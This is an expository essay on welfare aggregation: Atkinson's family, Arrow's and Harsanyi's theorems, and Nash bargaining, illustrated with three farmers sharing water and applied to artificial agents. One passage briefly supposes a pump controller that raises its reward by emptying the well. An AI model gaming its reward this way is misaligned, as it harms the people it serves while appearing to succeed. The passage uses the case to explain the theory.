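W(α) = ((u₁^α + u₂^α + … + uₙ^α) / n)^(1/α), with α no greater than 1

*Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) credits this family to the economist Anthony Atkinson. A lower α gives more weight to the worse-off. At α = 1 the formula gives the average utility, which ranks outcomes the same way as the sum when the number of agents is fixed. At α = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but as α approaches 0 its value approaches the nth root of the product of the utilities. As α falls towards minus infinity, the value approaches the minimum utility.

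In the example, plan A has the highest W(α) when α is between about 0.79 and 1, plan C when α is between about −1.4 and 0.79, and plan B when α is below about −1.4. Plan C is therefore the best choice for a wide range of attitudes to inequality, not just those close to the product.

As α decreases, the family's limit is the minimum according to Zhong and colleagues, but leximin according to *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018). Both are right in a sense. The values of W(α) converge to the minimum, but the rankings converge to leximin, because for any two outcomes that leximin ranks differently, a low enough α ranks them the same way.

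A planner who minimises costs has to adapt the family. Suppose two agents have costs of 1 and 9 under one plan and 5 each under another. The products are 9 and 25, so minimising the product would select the unequal plan. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) recommends powers greater than 1 for costs. Squaring the costs gives totals of 82 and 50, so the planner would choose the equal plan. As the power grows without limit, the rule approaches minimising the largest individual cost. The NAEL formula uses a power of 1, so it ranks these two plans equally.

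### Properties that tell the functions apart

Economists compare welfare functions by listing conditions that a reasonable function might satisfy. *Strong Pareto* requires that an outcome rank higher if it is better for someone and worse for no one. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) uses *weak Pareto* for the condition that requires this only when everyone is better off. The minimum satisfies the weak condition but not the strong one, since it ranks plan A and (1, 1, 1) equally.

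*Anonymity* requires that it make no difference who gets which utility, so (10, 10, 1) and (1, 10, 10) must rank equally.

The *Pigou–Dalton transfer principle* concerns transfers that narrow the gap between a better-off agent and a worse-off one without changing their total or anyone else's utility. Its strict form requires every such transfer to count as an improvement, while a weaker form requires only that the transfer not count as making things worse. Suppose Ines transfers 2 units to Vera under plan A, which changes the utilities to (8, 10, 3). The sum is still 21, so it satisfies only the weaker form. If Tomas then transfers 1 unit to Ines, the utilities become (9, 9, 3) and the minimum stays at 3, so the minimum also satisfies only the weaker form. The product rises both times, from 100 to 240 and then to 243.

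*Separability* requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the utilities of people who are equally well off in both. Endriss shows that maximin violates it, using the outcomes (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5), which maximin ranks equally because they have the same minimum. If the first agent's utility rises by 10 in both, the minimums become 7 and 3, so maximin now prefers the first outcome. A planner who uses maximin may therefore need to know how well off people are even if the decision doesn't affect them, while a planner who uses the sum can ignore them.

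| | Strong Pareto | Anonymity | Strict Pigou–Dalton | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Weighted sum (unequal weights)** | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Minimum** | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Leximin** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Product (positive utilities)** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The product also satisfies *continuity*, but leximin does not. Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than another, it remain better after sufficiently small changes in everyone's utility. Leximin ranks (1, 9, 12, 15) above (1, 7, 50, 100), because the worst-off agents tie at 1 and 9 exceeds 7. But if everyone in the first outcome loses any amount, the ranking reverses, because the worst-off agent now has less than 1.

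The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) reports that a ranking that satisfies all these conditions must be *prioritarian*. Such a ranking transforms each utility with a function that rises more and more slowly, then adds up the results, so an extra unit of utility counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. The product of utilities is prioritarian when all utilities are positive, because maximising it is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms.

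A planner can also favour the worse-off by weighting utilities according to their rank, regardless of whose they are. With a weight of 3 for the lowest utility, 2 for the middle one and 1 for the highest, plan A scores 33, plan B 34 and plan C 36. Such *generalised Gini* rankings satisfy anonymity and the strict transfer principle but not separability, since changing an unaffected person's utility can change other people's ranks and therefore their weights.

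### The price of fairness

How much total utility does a planner give up by choosing a fairer plan? In 2011 Bertsimas and colleagues defined the *price of fairness* as the proportional loss:

Price of fairness = (highest possible sum − sum under the fair plan) / highest possible sum

In the example, the highest possible sum is 21. Choosing plan B for its higher minimum reduces the sum to 18, a loss of about 14%, and choosing plan C for its higher product reduces it to 20, a loss of about 5%.

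Bertsimas and colleagues also proved upper limits on this price. With n players, it is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for the product and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness, their version of leximin. These limits are about 18% and 25% for three players and 81% and 96% for a hundred, and some examples reach them. The proofs assume that every player has the same maximum achievable utility and that any average of two achievable outcomes is also achievable, for instance by choosing between them at random. The farmers' example meets neither condition. Without the second condition, the price can come arbitrarily close to 100% even with two players.

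The price of fairness is based on total welfare. A planner who cares most about the worst-off would instead judge that choosing plan A over plan B reduces welfare from 5 to 1, a loss of 80%. The 14% price of fairness is useful for comparing plans, but it does not show that the planner has lost anything worth having.

The plan with the highest sum may be impossible to put into practice. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of American air traffic control, where delays cost airlines an estimated $10 billion in the year to September 2008. Researchers had published many methods for minimising the total cost, but most remained unused. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute this to concerns about fairness, since some airlines would have been worse off than under existing practice.

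### Hard cases

Robert Nozick's *utility monster*, from 1974, is a being that gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. Suppose three farmers and a monster share 12 buckets of water, and each bucket is worth 1 unit of utility to a farmer and 100 to the monster. The sum of their utilities is highest if the monster gets all 12 buckets. The product is highest if everyone gets 3, because multiplying one agent's utilities by a constant does not affect which division has the highest product. The minimum is highest if the monster gets about 0.04 of a bucket and the farmers split the rest equally, which gives all four the same utility.

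Derek Parfit replied, in a passage that Barabo quotes, that nobody can imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life. If so, intuitions about the utility monster are poor evidence against summing welfare. Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* instead imagines a monster that starts out suffering massively, and argues that our intuitions may then favour helping it. But this monster is also the worst-off being in the example, so the intuition supports giving priority to the worse-off at least as much as it supports summing welfare.

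Ordinary cases are harder to dismiss. If an illness halves what Vera gets from each bucket, and each bucket is worth as much as the last, the sum is highest when she gets no water. Defenders of the sum can reply that each extra unit of a resource usually matters less to people the more they already have. Suppose two farmers share 2 units of water and each one's utility is the square root of their share. An equal division gives a total of 2, compared with 1.41 if one farmer takes everything. This makes maximizing the sum much less harsh but does not fully answer the objection, because if Vera's illness halves her utility from any given share, the highest total still leaves her with only a fifth of the water.

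The minimum has the opposite problem. In a case from Thomas Nagel, to which Parfit added numbers, a parent can move to the city, where a healthy child would have a utility of 20 and a seriously ill child 10, or to the suburbs, where they would have 25 and 9. The sum and the product are both higher in the suburbs (34 against 30, and 225 against 200), but the minimum is higher in the city. Many people would also choose the city. However, the minimum would still favour the city if the healthy child had a utility of 1,000 in the suburbs, and so would leximin, because both rules satisfy *Hammond Equity*. Under this condition, a change leads to an outcome at least as good as the original if a worse-off person gains and a better-off person loses but remains the better off, however small the gain or large the loss.

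John Rawls, the philosopher most closely associated with maximin, meant it for the basic institutions of a society, and denied that such extreme trade-offs would arise there. That defence doesn't help a planner who makes many individual decisions, some of which may involve such trade-offs. Another reply is that those who make the sacrifice still end up at least as well off as the person they help. This is a good reason for the healthy child to give up 5 units, but a much weaker reason to give up 980 so that the other child can gain 1.

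The product works poorly when someone's utility is near zero. If Vera's utility is 0.01 and Ines's is 10, the product rises if Vera goes up to 0.03 and Ines drops to 5, because tripling one factor outweighs halving another. If anyone's utility is exactly zero, the product is zero however well everyone else does, so (10, 10, 0) and (1, 1, 0) score the same. Negative utilities are worse, because two of them multiply to a positive number, so the outcome (−10, −10, 1) has a product of 100, the same as plan A.

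Defenders of the product reply that utility should be measured from a meaningful baseline, such as what each agent would have without an agreement. The formula then applies only to outcomes that leave everyone above that baseline. Where there is no natural baseline, a designer can add a constant to everyone's utility to keep it positive, as Zhong and colleagues do, but they acknowledge that different constants may lead to different choices. In the farmers' example, adding 20 to every utility gives products of 18,900 for plan A, 17,550 for plan B and 18,816 for plan C, so plan A replaces plan C as the winner even though the harvests are the same.

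### What the numbers measure

"Welfare" can mean the satisfaction of preferences, the quality of experience or, in work on learning agents, a reward a designer assigned. The philosopher John Broome warns in *Lessons from economics* that economists use even "utility" ambiguously.

If welfare is *preference satisfaction*, an outcome is good for people to the extent that it gives them what they want. Their choices are then evidence of their welfare. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, estimate each group's preferences from its comparisons between pairs of responses. But people can adapt their preferences to bad circumstances, as the villagers with dry taps might. If Vera is so used to a dry field that her utility under plan A is 9 instead of 1, plan A has the highest sum, minimum and product, even if her utility under the other two plans would be 10.

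If welfare is *experience*, it depends on how a life feels to the person living it. Suppose Ines wants the well to be full for her grandchildren, and it fills up after her death. Her preference is satisfied, but her experience is no better. Now suppose Tomas spends a happy summer believing that a distant field is thriving when the crop has failed. His experience is good, although he hasn't got what he wanted.

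An *assigned reward* is different from both. In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a number that the program receives after each action, and the program learns to increase its total. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) applies the sum, the minimum and the product to two learning agents' value functions, which measure the reward each agent can expect. The formulas are the same as for people, but the result describes only the agents' rewards. If the designer of a pump controller doubles its reward for each litre, nobody's harvest improves, and the controller could get more reward by emptying the well.

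A reward can stand in for a person's welfare if it rises and falls with what is good for that person. Confirming that it does requires evidence about the person, because a high reward shows only that the program has done well by its designer's measure. Three pump controllers can therefore receive equal rewards while the three farmers get very unequal shares of water.

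## Whether individual welfare can be added up

The watering plans gave Ines, Tomas and Vera utilities of (10, 10, 1) under plan A, (7, 6, 5) under plan B and (8, 8, 4) under plan C. Those figures put all three farmers on a single scale, but many economists have denied that such a scale exists. Without it, a planner might know only how each farmer ranks the plans. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about how little a planner can do with rankings alone.

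### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered procedures that take everybody's ranking of some alternatives and produce a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that a good procedure might satisfy:

1. *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works for every combination of individual rankings. Three people can rank three plans in 2,197 ways, counting ties.
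2. *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, the group ranks it higher.
4. *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail.
5. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two alternatives depends only on how individuals rank those two.

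Arrow proved that no procedure satisfies all five when there are more than two alternatives.

Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. Suppose Ines ranks the plans A, B, C; Tomas ranks them B, C, A; and Vera ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The *Borda count*, which gives a plan two points for each first place and one for each second place, always produces a ranking but violates independence. Under the farmers' original utilities, Ines and Tomas both rank the plans A, C, B, while Vera ranks them B, C, A. Plan A gets 4 points and plan C gets 3. If Vera moves plan C above plan B, plans A and C tie at 4, although no farmer has changed how they rank A against C.

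The rankings that produce the voting cycle also show why the theorem holds. Suppose Ines and Tomas always get their way when they agree. Both prefer B to C, so the group ranks B above C. If the group also ranks B above A, Tomas has prevailed against the other two. If it does not, then A is at least as good as B and therefore better than C, so Ines has prevailed against the other two on A and C. By independence, whoever prevailed would do so on the same pair whatever anyone thought of the third plan. The Pareto and domain conditions can then be used to extend that person's power to every pair. Weak Pareto ensures that the whole population gets its way when everyone agrees, so the argument can start with everyone and be repeated for smaller groups until a single dictator remains.

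Narrowing the range of permitted rankings sometimes helps, but not where people only want more for themselves. If the farmers vote on how to divide the water, two of them can always outvote the third and split the third's share, so any division can be defeated. Amartya Sen, in his Nobel lecture *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), points out that majority rule is thoroughly inconsistent in such problems, which are central to welfare economics.

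### What comparisons between people add

Arrow deliberately excluded comparisons of welfare between people. He wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", as most economists then believed. Sen attributes the impossibility more to this restriction than to any flaw in the idea of social welfare. Vera prefers plan B to plan A whether the difference is most of her harvest or a single bean, so a procedure that uses only rankings must treat the two cases alike.

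Measuring how strongly each person prefers one plan to another does not avoid the theorem. Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains when each person's utilities have a meaningful scale but the scales can't be compared between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explain that two plans provide only two numbers per person, and that changing the person's unit and zero point can turn these into any other two numbers in the same order. If such changes carry no information, the order is the only information left.

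Comparing welfare between people makes it possible again to combine individual welfare into a collective measure, and each welfare function needs its own kind of comparison. We can find out which kind by changing the farmers' numbers and seeing whether the choice of plan changes.

| Change to the utilities | Highest sum | Highest minimum | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | A | B | C |
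| **Multiply Vera's by 10** | B | A | C |
| **Add 10 to Vera's** | A | A | A |
| **Add 20 to everyone's** | A | B | A |
| **Take the square root of everyone's** | C | B | C |

The *sum* requires comparable units. Multiplying Vera's utilities by 10 makes each unit of her harvest count ten times as much, so plan B now has the highest total, 63. Adding 10 to her utilities raises all three totals equally, so plan A still has the highest. A planner who uses the sum can therefore ignore where each person's zero lies, but must know whether Vera's gain is larger than Ines's loss.

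The *minimum* requires comparable levels, because the planner must identify the worst-off person. Either change to Vera's numbers alone makes Ines or Tomas the worst off under plan B, so plan A then has the highest minimum. But the planner doesn't need to know how much worse off anyone is. Any change that preserves the order of all nine utilities, such as taking their square roots, leaves plan B as the choice. Leximin also requires only comparable levels.

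The *product* requires a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit. Multiplying Vera's utilities by 10 multiplies every plan's product by 10, so plan C still has the highest product. Adding 10 to her utilities moves her zero and changes the products to 1,100 for plan A, 630 for plan B and 896 for plan C, which ranks plan A above plan C.

Blackorby and Bossert also report that each kind of information allows few functions. Suppose a ranking for three or more people satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and a mild condition against always favouring inequality. If only levels are comparable, the ranking must be leximin. If levels and differences are both comparable but no zero point has meaning, it must either be leximin or agree with the sum whenever two sums differ. Neither option gives moderate extra weight to the worse-off, as the product does. Roberts (2006), in *Social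 Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, likewise concludes that rules with this much information must still ignore a range of distributional issues. Sen's approach does escape Arrow's theorem, but it allows few rules unless utilities also have a meaningful zero.

The economist Lionel Robbins questioned whether there is any evidence for comparing different people's welfare, writing in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's reply that people could hardly understand anyone else's mind without comparing it to their own. Sen adds that the comparisons need not be exact. Few would doubt that the Romans who suffered when the city burned lost more in total than the emperor Nero gained, even though nobody can measure his enjoyment exactly.

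Rough comparisons can settle the farmers' problem too. If one unit on Vera's scale is worth between 0.5 and 1.25 units on the others', plan A has the highest total at every value in that range. If it is worth between 1 and 2, the planner can rule out plan B but can't choose between A and C. The comparisons can also be about things other than feelings. John Rawls compared people's resources, and Sen compares their *capabilities*, meaning what they are actually able to do and be.

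### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, approached the problem through risk. His theorem concerns *prospects*, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and has three premises:

1. Each individual's evaluation of prospects obeys expected utility theory.
2. The group's evaluation of prospects obeys it too.
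3. If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

Expected utility theory measures utility with gambles. Suppose a middling harvest is exactly as good for Ines as a 70% chance of her best harvest and a 30% chance of a dry field. If the dry field has a utility of 0 and the best harvest a utility of 1, the middling harvest has a utility of 0.7. The theory's most disputed axiom is that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others doesn't change which of them is better. This axiom is also called *independence*, but it is unrelated to Arrow's condition.

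These premises imply that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Mongin (1994) states the result as u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b, where each a is a weight and b is a constant. He assumes only that the group is indifferent whenever everyone is, which allows zero or negative weights. The stronger form of the third premise makes all the weights positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an intuitive proof, adapted here to two farmers. Let a be the utility of some harvest for Ines and s the utility of some harvest for Tomas, each on a scale from 0 for a dry field to 1 for the best harvest. The group's own scale, W, gives 0 to two dry fields and 1 to two best harvests. Consider two coin tosses:

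- Heads gives both farmers their harvests, and tails leaves both fields dry.
- Heads gives Ines her harvest and leaves Tomas's field dry, and tails gives Tomas his harvest and leaves hers dry.

Each farmer has an even chance of a harvest in either toss, so the tosses are equally good for both of them. By the third premise they are also equally good for the group. The second premise makes the group's utility for a toss the average of its utilities for the two results, so

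½W(a, s) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, s)

Since W(0, 0) is zero, W(a, s) = W(a, 0) + W(0, s). The remaining step is to evaluate each farmer's part separately. When Tomas's field is certain to be dry, only Ines's prospects vary, and the group's ranking must follow hers. Her harvest is as good for her as a probability a of the best harvest and otherwise a dry field, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Tomas, which gives

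W(a, s) = w × a + v × s

where w is the group's utility when Ines has her best harvest and Tomas a dry field, and v is its utility in the reverse case. If w is 0.6 and v is 0.4, harvests with utilities of 0.5 and 0.75 give the group a utility of 0.6.

The proof shows what goes wrong when planners use other functions. Suppose a planner scores each outcome by its minimum utility and each prospect by its expected score. One prospect has a 40% chance of giving both farmers their best harvest and otherwise leaves both with nothing. In the second, a coin toss gives one farmer the best harvest and the other nothing. The planner scores these at 0.4 and 0 and chooses the first, although the second is better for both farmers because it gives each a 50% chance of the best harvest. Scoring outcomes by the product of the farmers' utilities leads to the same choice.

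The planner could instead calculate each farmer's expected utility first and take the minimum. The coin toss then scores 0.5 and the other prospect 0.4, so the planner prefers the coin toss, as both farmers do. But the planner also prefers the coin toss to giving the harvest outright to either Ines or Tomas, each of which scores 0. This violates the premise that the group obeys expected utility theory.

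### Fair lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a group should sometimes violate this premise. Suppose the last bucket of water can save either Ines's crop or Tomas's, and their claims are equal, so the group is indifferent between giving it to her and giving it to him. The independence axiom implies that the group must also be indifferent between either of these and tossing a coin, because the toss can only lead to one of two equally good results. But most people would think the toss is fairer.

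Broome replies that fairness can be part of the outcome. Tomas losing a fair toss is then a different outcome from Tomas losing because the planner favoured Ines, and the second is worse. To fit the third premise, the unfairness must also be worse for somebody, presumably Tomas. This seems reasonable if he resents being treated unfairly or has a claim to fair treatment. But if a planner can always add details to the outcomes, no pattern of choices will count as inconsistent, so the reply needs some limit on which details matter.

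A planner who rejects this reply and prefers tossing a coin for its own sake faces another problem. After the coin lands in Ines's favor, the planner can again either give her the bucket or toss a coin. If tossing was better the first time, it should be better now, so the planner never hands over the bucket. The planner can avoid this by counting the toss that has already happened, which means describing outcomes by their history, as Broome does. Diamond's case is therefore compatible with a weighted sum, but not with one whose utilities depend only on the size of each harvest.

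### Utility and well-being

Harsanyi's utilities are derived from preferences over gambles, so they may not measure how well anyone's life is going. Sen raised this objection in the 1970s, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate it with a simple case. Two people can have 5 units of well-being each, or one can have 10 and the other none, and total well-being is the same either way. But if each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, total utility is 4.47 for the equal division and 3.16 for the unequal one. The theorem's weighted sum is therefore higher for the equal division, which makes it prioritarian rather than utilitarian in well-being.

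John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. Many sets of numbers represent the same preferences, and the theorem uses one set because it fits the expected utility formula. A different set would represent the individuals' preferences equally well but turn the group's sum into a more complicated formula. On this view, the theorem shows how to represent a group's ranking but gives no reason to think the numbers being added measure welfare.

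Harsanyi's defenders can close the gap by adopting what Broome calls *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, the claim that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected well-being is at least as high. Utility then rises in a straight line with well-being. The hypothesis is hard to believe at first, because it implies that being certain of a decent life is just as good as having a 50% chance of twice as much well-being and a 50% chance of none.

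The difficulty eases if well-being has no natural unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow a comparison from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in which warehouse workers may know which of two boxes is bigger without knowing what "twice as big" means, because it could refer to the sides, the faces or the volume. If "twice as much well-being" is vague in the same way, we could use gambles to give it a meaning. Bernoulli's hypothesis then becomes true by definition, although the resulting utilitarianism may be less exciting than one in which we discover an independent quantity and aim to maximise it.

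Other ways to define the unit have their own assumptions. The *person trade-off* method gives a state of health a value of 1/5 if bringing five people up to that state is as good as bringing one person to full health. This assumes that welfare adds up across people. The *time trade-off* method compares how many years in one state are as good as a year in another, which assumes that welfare adds up across a life. Counting the smallest improvements a person can notice avoids both assumptions, but gives more weight to people who are more sensitive.

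Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer Sen differently. They start with a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk, where the sum of welfare is already meaningful, and assume that it extends to a ranking of lotteries that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem's formula is then a weighted version of that sum. This answers the objection that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but someone who doubts that welfare can be added up even without risk will not accept the starting point.

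Even without these replies, the theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If it is better for Ines to avoid a fair gamble with her well-being, the group's sum favours equality in well-being by a corresponding amount. A planner who accepts Harsanyi's premises can't treat people as indifferent to such risks in their own lives and then give extra weight to the worse-off when people's interests conflict.

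Designers of artificial agents have reason to distinguish these senses of utility. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* advises designers to drop any extra term for equality that conflicts with the theorem's premises. It also warns that intuitions about sharing goods may mislead us about utility. The warning is sound for water, since a sum of utilities can favour equal shares without an extra term. Whether it also holds for well-being depends on the answer to Sen.

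### The missing weights

Harsanyi's theorem rules out the product and the minimum as general methods for choosing among prospects. But any positive weights satisfy its premises, so a planner who follows it can still justify any of the three watering plans by adjusting Vera's weight.

The weights also have no meaning apart from the units. If we multiply Vera's utilities by 10 and divide her weight by 10, the group's ranking stays the same. Giving everyone a weight of 1 treats them equally only if a unit of utility is worth the same in each person's life.

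Gustafsson and Kowalczyk fill the gap with a *principle of impartiality*, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If Ines has a high level and Vera a low one, and they swap, the group's total utility must stay the same. Because this holds for any two levels, both women's utilities must depend on well-being in the same way, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices. The planner can then use one function for everyone and give everyone the same weight. However, the principle applies only if we can already tell when Ines's level equals Vera's.

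In another theorem, from 1953, Harsanyi reached the same point by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone. With three farmers, the observer's expected utility is one third of the sum of their utilities. But the observer has to compare being Ines, with Ines's tastes and circumstances, to being Vera, with Vera's, which is again an interpersonal comparison.

Philosophers disagree about whether the aggregation theorem supplies these comparisons. Richard Jeffrey thought they follow from a fair group ranking together with the individuals' preferences, whereas Broome thought the theorem presupposes them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Jacob Nebel that both are wrong. Harsanyi held that a rational and impartial person must act as if making the comparisons, even where the facts are insufficient. That seems to be the most the theorem can establish. A planner's weights show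 what the planner would give up for whom, but they are not evidence that Vera benefits more from a bucket of water than Ines does.

### When people have different beliefs

Harsanyi's prospects come with known probabilities, but people who face the same decision often disagree about how likely its results are. The third premise then becomes much less attractive. Suppose Ines and Tomas quarrel over the well and decide to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, −3 to losing and 0 to not fighting, and each is 90% confident of winning. Fighting has an expected utility for each of them of

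0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6

So both prefer to fight, and a planner who respects unanimous preferences must let them. Yet one will win and the other will lose, so the total is −2 whoever wins. No belief about the likely winner would make the duel worthwhile for a planner who weighs the two duellists equally.

Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. Ines and Tomas agree about the duel only because they disagree about both who will win and who ought to win. These disagreements cancel out, so the planner cannot infer from their shared preference that they share a reason for it.

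Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that the problem is general. If a group combines its members' beliefs into one set of probabilities and, separately, their values into one set of utilities, it can't maximise expected utility and always respect unanimous preferences unless it gives one member dictatorial power. A planner who averages both the farmers' forecasts and their interests must therefore be willing to overrule them sometimes, even when they agree.

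Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler accepted this in 2004 and weakened the unanimity premise so that unanimous preferences bind the group only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the relevant events. The group's utilities are then a weighted combination of its members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted combination of theirs. The premise no longer covers the duel, so the planner may forbid it. But it no longer protects ordinary bets either. If Ines and Tomas each stake a coffee on tomorrow's weather, most people would say that their agreement is reason enough to let them, however different their forecasts are.

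In 2017, Andrew Critch studied an artificial agent that acts over time for several *principals*, the people it serves, who have different beliefs. He found that the agent can't keep the principals' weights fixed if it is to be Pareto optimal by their own initial expectations. At each point, it must multiply each principal's initial weight by the probability that the principal's beliefs initially gave to everything the agent has observed since.

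Suppose an irrigation agent starts with equal weights for Ines, who thinks each month has an 80% chance of being dry, and Tomas, who thinks the chance is 20%. After one dry month, the ratio of their weights is 0.8 to 0.2, and after a second it is 0.64 to 0.04. The agent now gives about 94% of the weight to Ines and 6% to Tomas.

Both farmers would have agreed to this at the start, in effect betting their future influence on their forecasts, because each expected to gain influence and do better. But the agreement depends on incompatible beliefs, just as the agreement to duel does, and Tomas's harvest still matters just as much to him even though he misjudged the weather. A designer who wants the weights to represent how much each person's welfare counts therefore has good reason to keep them fixed. The case for letting them shift is stronger when they represent a negotiated share of control.

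### Scales and copies of artificial agents

Interpersonal comparisons of utility are even harder when the agents are artificial. People resemble one another in their bodies, needs and expressions, which gives Davidson's kind of comparison a basis. A learning program's reward is a number that a designer assigned, and multiplying all its rewards by 10 leaves its best course of action unchanged. An observer therefore can't tell from the program's behaviour which scale is right.

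A designer might *normalise* the rewards by using a fixed rule to put them on a common scale. If three pump controllers have the same utilities as the farmers, three simple rules lead to three different choices. Each figure in the table is the sum of the normalised utilities.

| Rule for each controller | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Set the lowest utility to 0 and the highest to 1** | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
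| **Divide by the highest utility** | 2.20 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
| **Divide by the lowest utility** | 4.10 | 7.00 | 6.48 |

Setting the range from 0 to 1 treats the gap between best and worst options as equally important for every agent. This is popular because it looks even-handed, but it means that a controller that would lose a whole crop counts for no more than one that would lose a bean. The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose plan D is added, with utilities of (0, 0, 5), which is worse than plan B for two controllers and no better for the third. Nobody would choose it, yet it widens the ranges of Ines's and Tomas's controllers. The totals become 2.00 for plan A, 2.30 for B and 2.35 for C, so C replaces A as the winner. Range normalisation avoids Arrow's impossibility by breaking his independence condition.

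An owner can exploit these rules. If the planner accepts raw rewards, Vera can multiply her controller's figures by 10 and get plan B, her favourite. Dividing by the highest utility removes the benefit of this trick, but she can still misreport the utility of one plan relative to another. If she reports her utility under plan C as 3 instead of 4, plan C's total falls from 2.40 to 2.20, and plan B wins.

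Owners can also copy their software. If Vera runs a second, identical controller and the planner adds up the utilities, the totals are 22 for plan A, 23 for plan B and 24 for plan C, so plan C wins. With four copies, plan B wins. The product is more sensitive to copying, since one extra copy changes the winner from plan C to plan B. The minimum stays the same however many copies there are, because no copy is worse off than the original. But a planner who adopts the minimum for this reason becomes vulnerable to an owner who reports artificially low utility levels.

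Harsanyi's theorem can't settle how to treat the copies because it starts from a fixed list of individuals. If the controllers matter only as representatives of the farmers, the planner should count Vera once, however many programs she runs. If each copy had its own welfare, leaving one out would be as arbitrary as leaving out one of two identical twins. Giving identical copies a single shared weight would stop owners from gaining by duplication. But an owner could then alter each copy slightly, and the planner would have to decide how different two programs must be to count separately.

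## Conflicting interests and disagreement about fairness

Even if the farmers agree on how to compare and add up their harvests, one of them may have good reason to refuse the outcome with the highest total. In the version of the pumping game where a sole defector gets 8, the total is highest when one farmer pumps freely and the other holds back. If Tomas is the one who pumps freely, he gets 8 and Ines gets 0. She would get 1 if they both pumped freely, so the outcome with the highest total leaves her worse off than having no agreement.

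The *disagreement point* is the list of utilities the parties get if they fail to agree, here (1, 1). An agreement is *individually rational* if it gives each party at least its utility at that point. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any party can bring about disagreement alone. Of the four outcomes of the pumping game, only mutual cooperation, at (3, 3), is better for both farmers than the disagreement point.

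They could do better by tossing a coin to decide who pumps freely, which gives each an expected harvest of 4. Both have reason to accept this before the toss. Afterwards, the loser would harvest 0 but could get 1 by pumping freely anyway, so the plan works only if something binds the loser to it. Alternatively, the farmer who harvests 8 could hand over half. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes this kind of solution for people who can pay each other and for whom each extra unit of money is worth as much as the last. They choose the deal with the highest total and divide the money so that both gain equally. Side payments can therefore make the deal with the highest total acceptable to both parties, provided that they have something to transfer and keep their promises.

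### Nash's solution

Where side payments are impossible, there are usually many agreements that both parties would prefer to disagreement, and they have to choose one. Nash imagined two rational bargainers with equal skill and full knowledge of each other's tastes, who could also agree to any lottery between the available deals. The following four conditions single out one agreement:

1. *Efficiency*: no other available agreement is better for both.
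2. *Symmetry*: if the situation is the same from both sides, both gain the same amount.
3. *Scale invariance*: changing the unit or zero point of either person's utility doesn't change the agreement.
4. *Contraction independence*: if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.

Nash's reason for the fourth condition is that two people who consider a bargain fair should also be willing to rule out some of the alternatives to it. The only rule that satisfies all four conditions maximises the product of the gains over the disagreement point, d:

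(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

This is the Nash product from the discussion of welfare functions, with the disagreement point as its zero.

The proof starts by rescaling both utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the highest product is (1, 1). No available agreement can then have a total above 2. If (2, 0.5) were available, for instance, the bargainers could mix a 10% chance of it with a 90% chance of (1, 1) to get (1.1, 0.95). The product would be 1.045, contradicting the assumption that 1 is the highest. So all the available agreements lie within a larger, symmetric set in which no total exceeds 2. Efficiency and symmetry require (1, 1) in that set, and contraction independence then requires the same choice from the original set.

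### Two rivals

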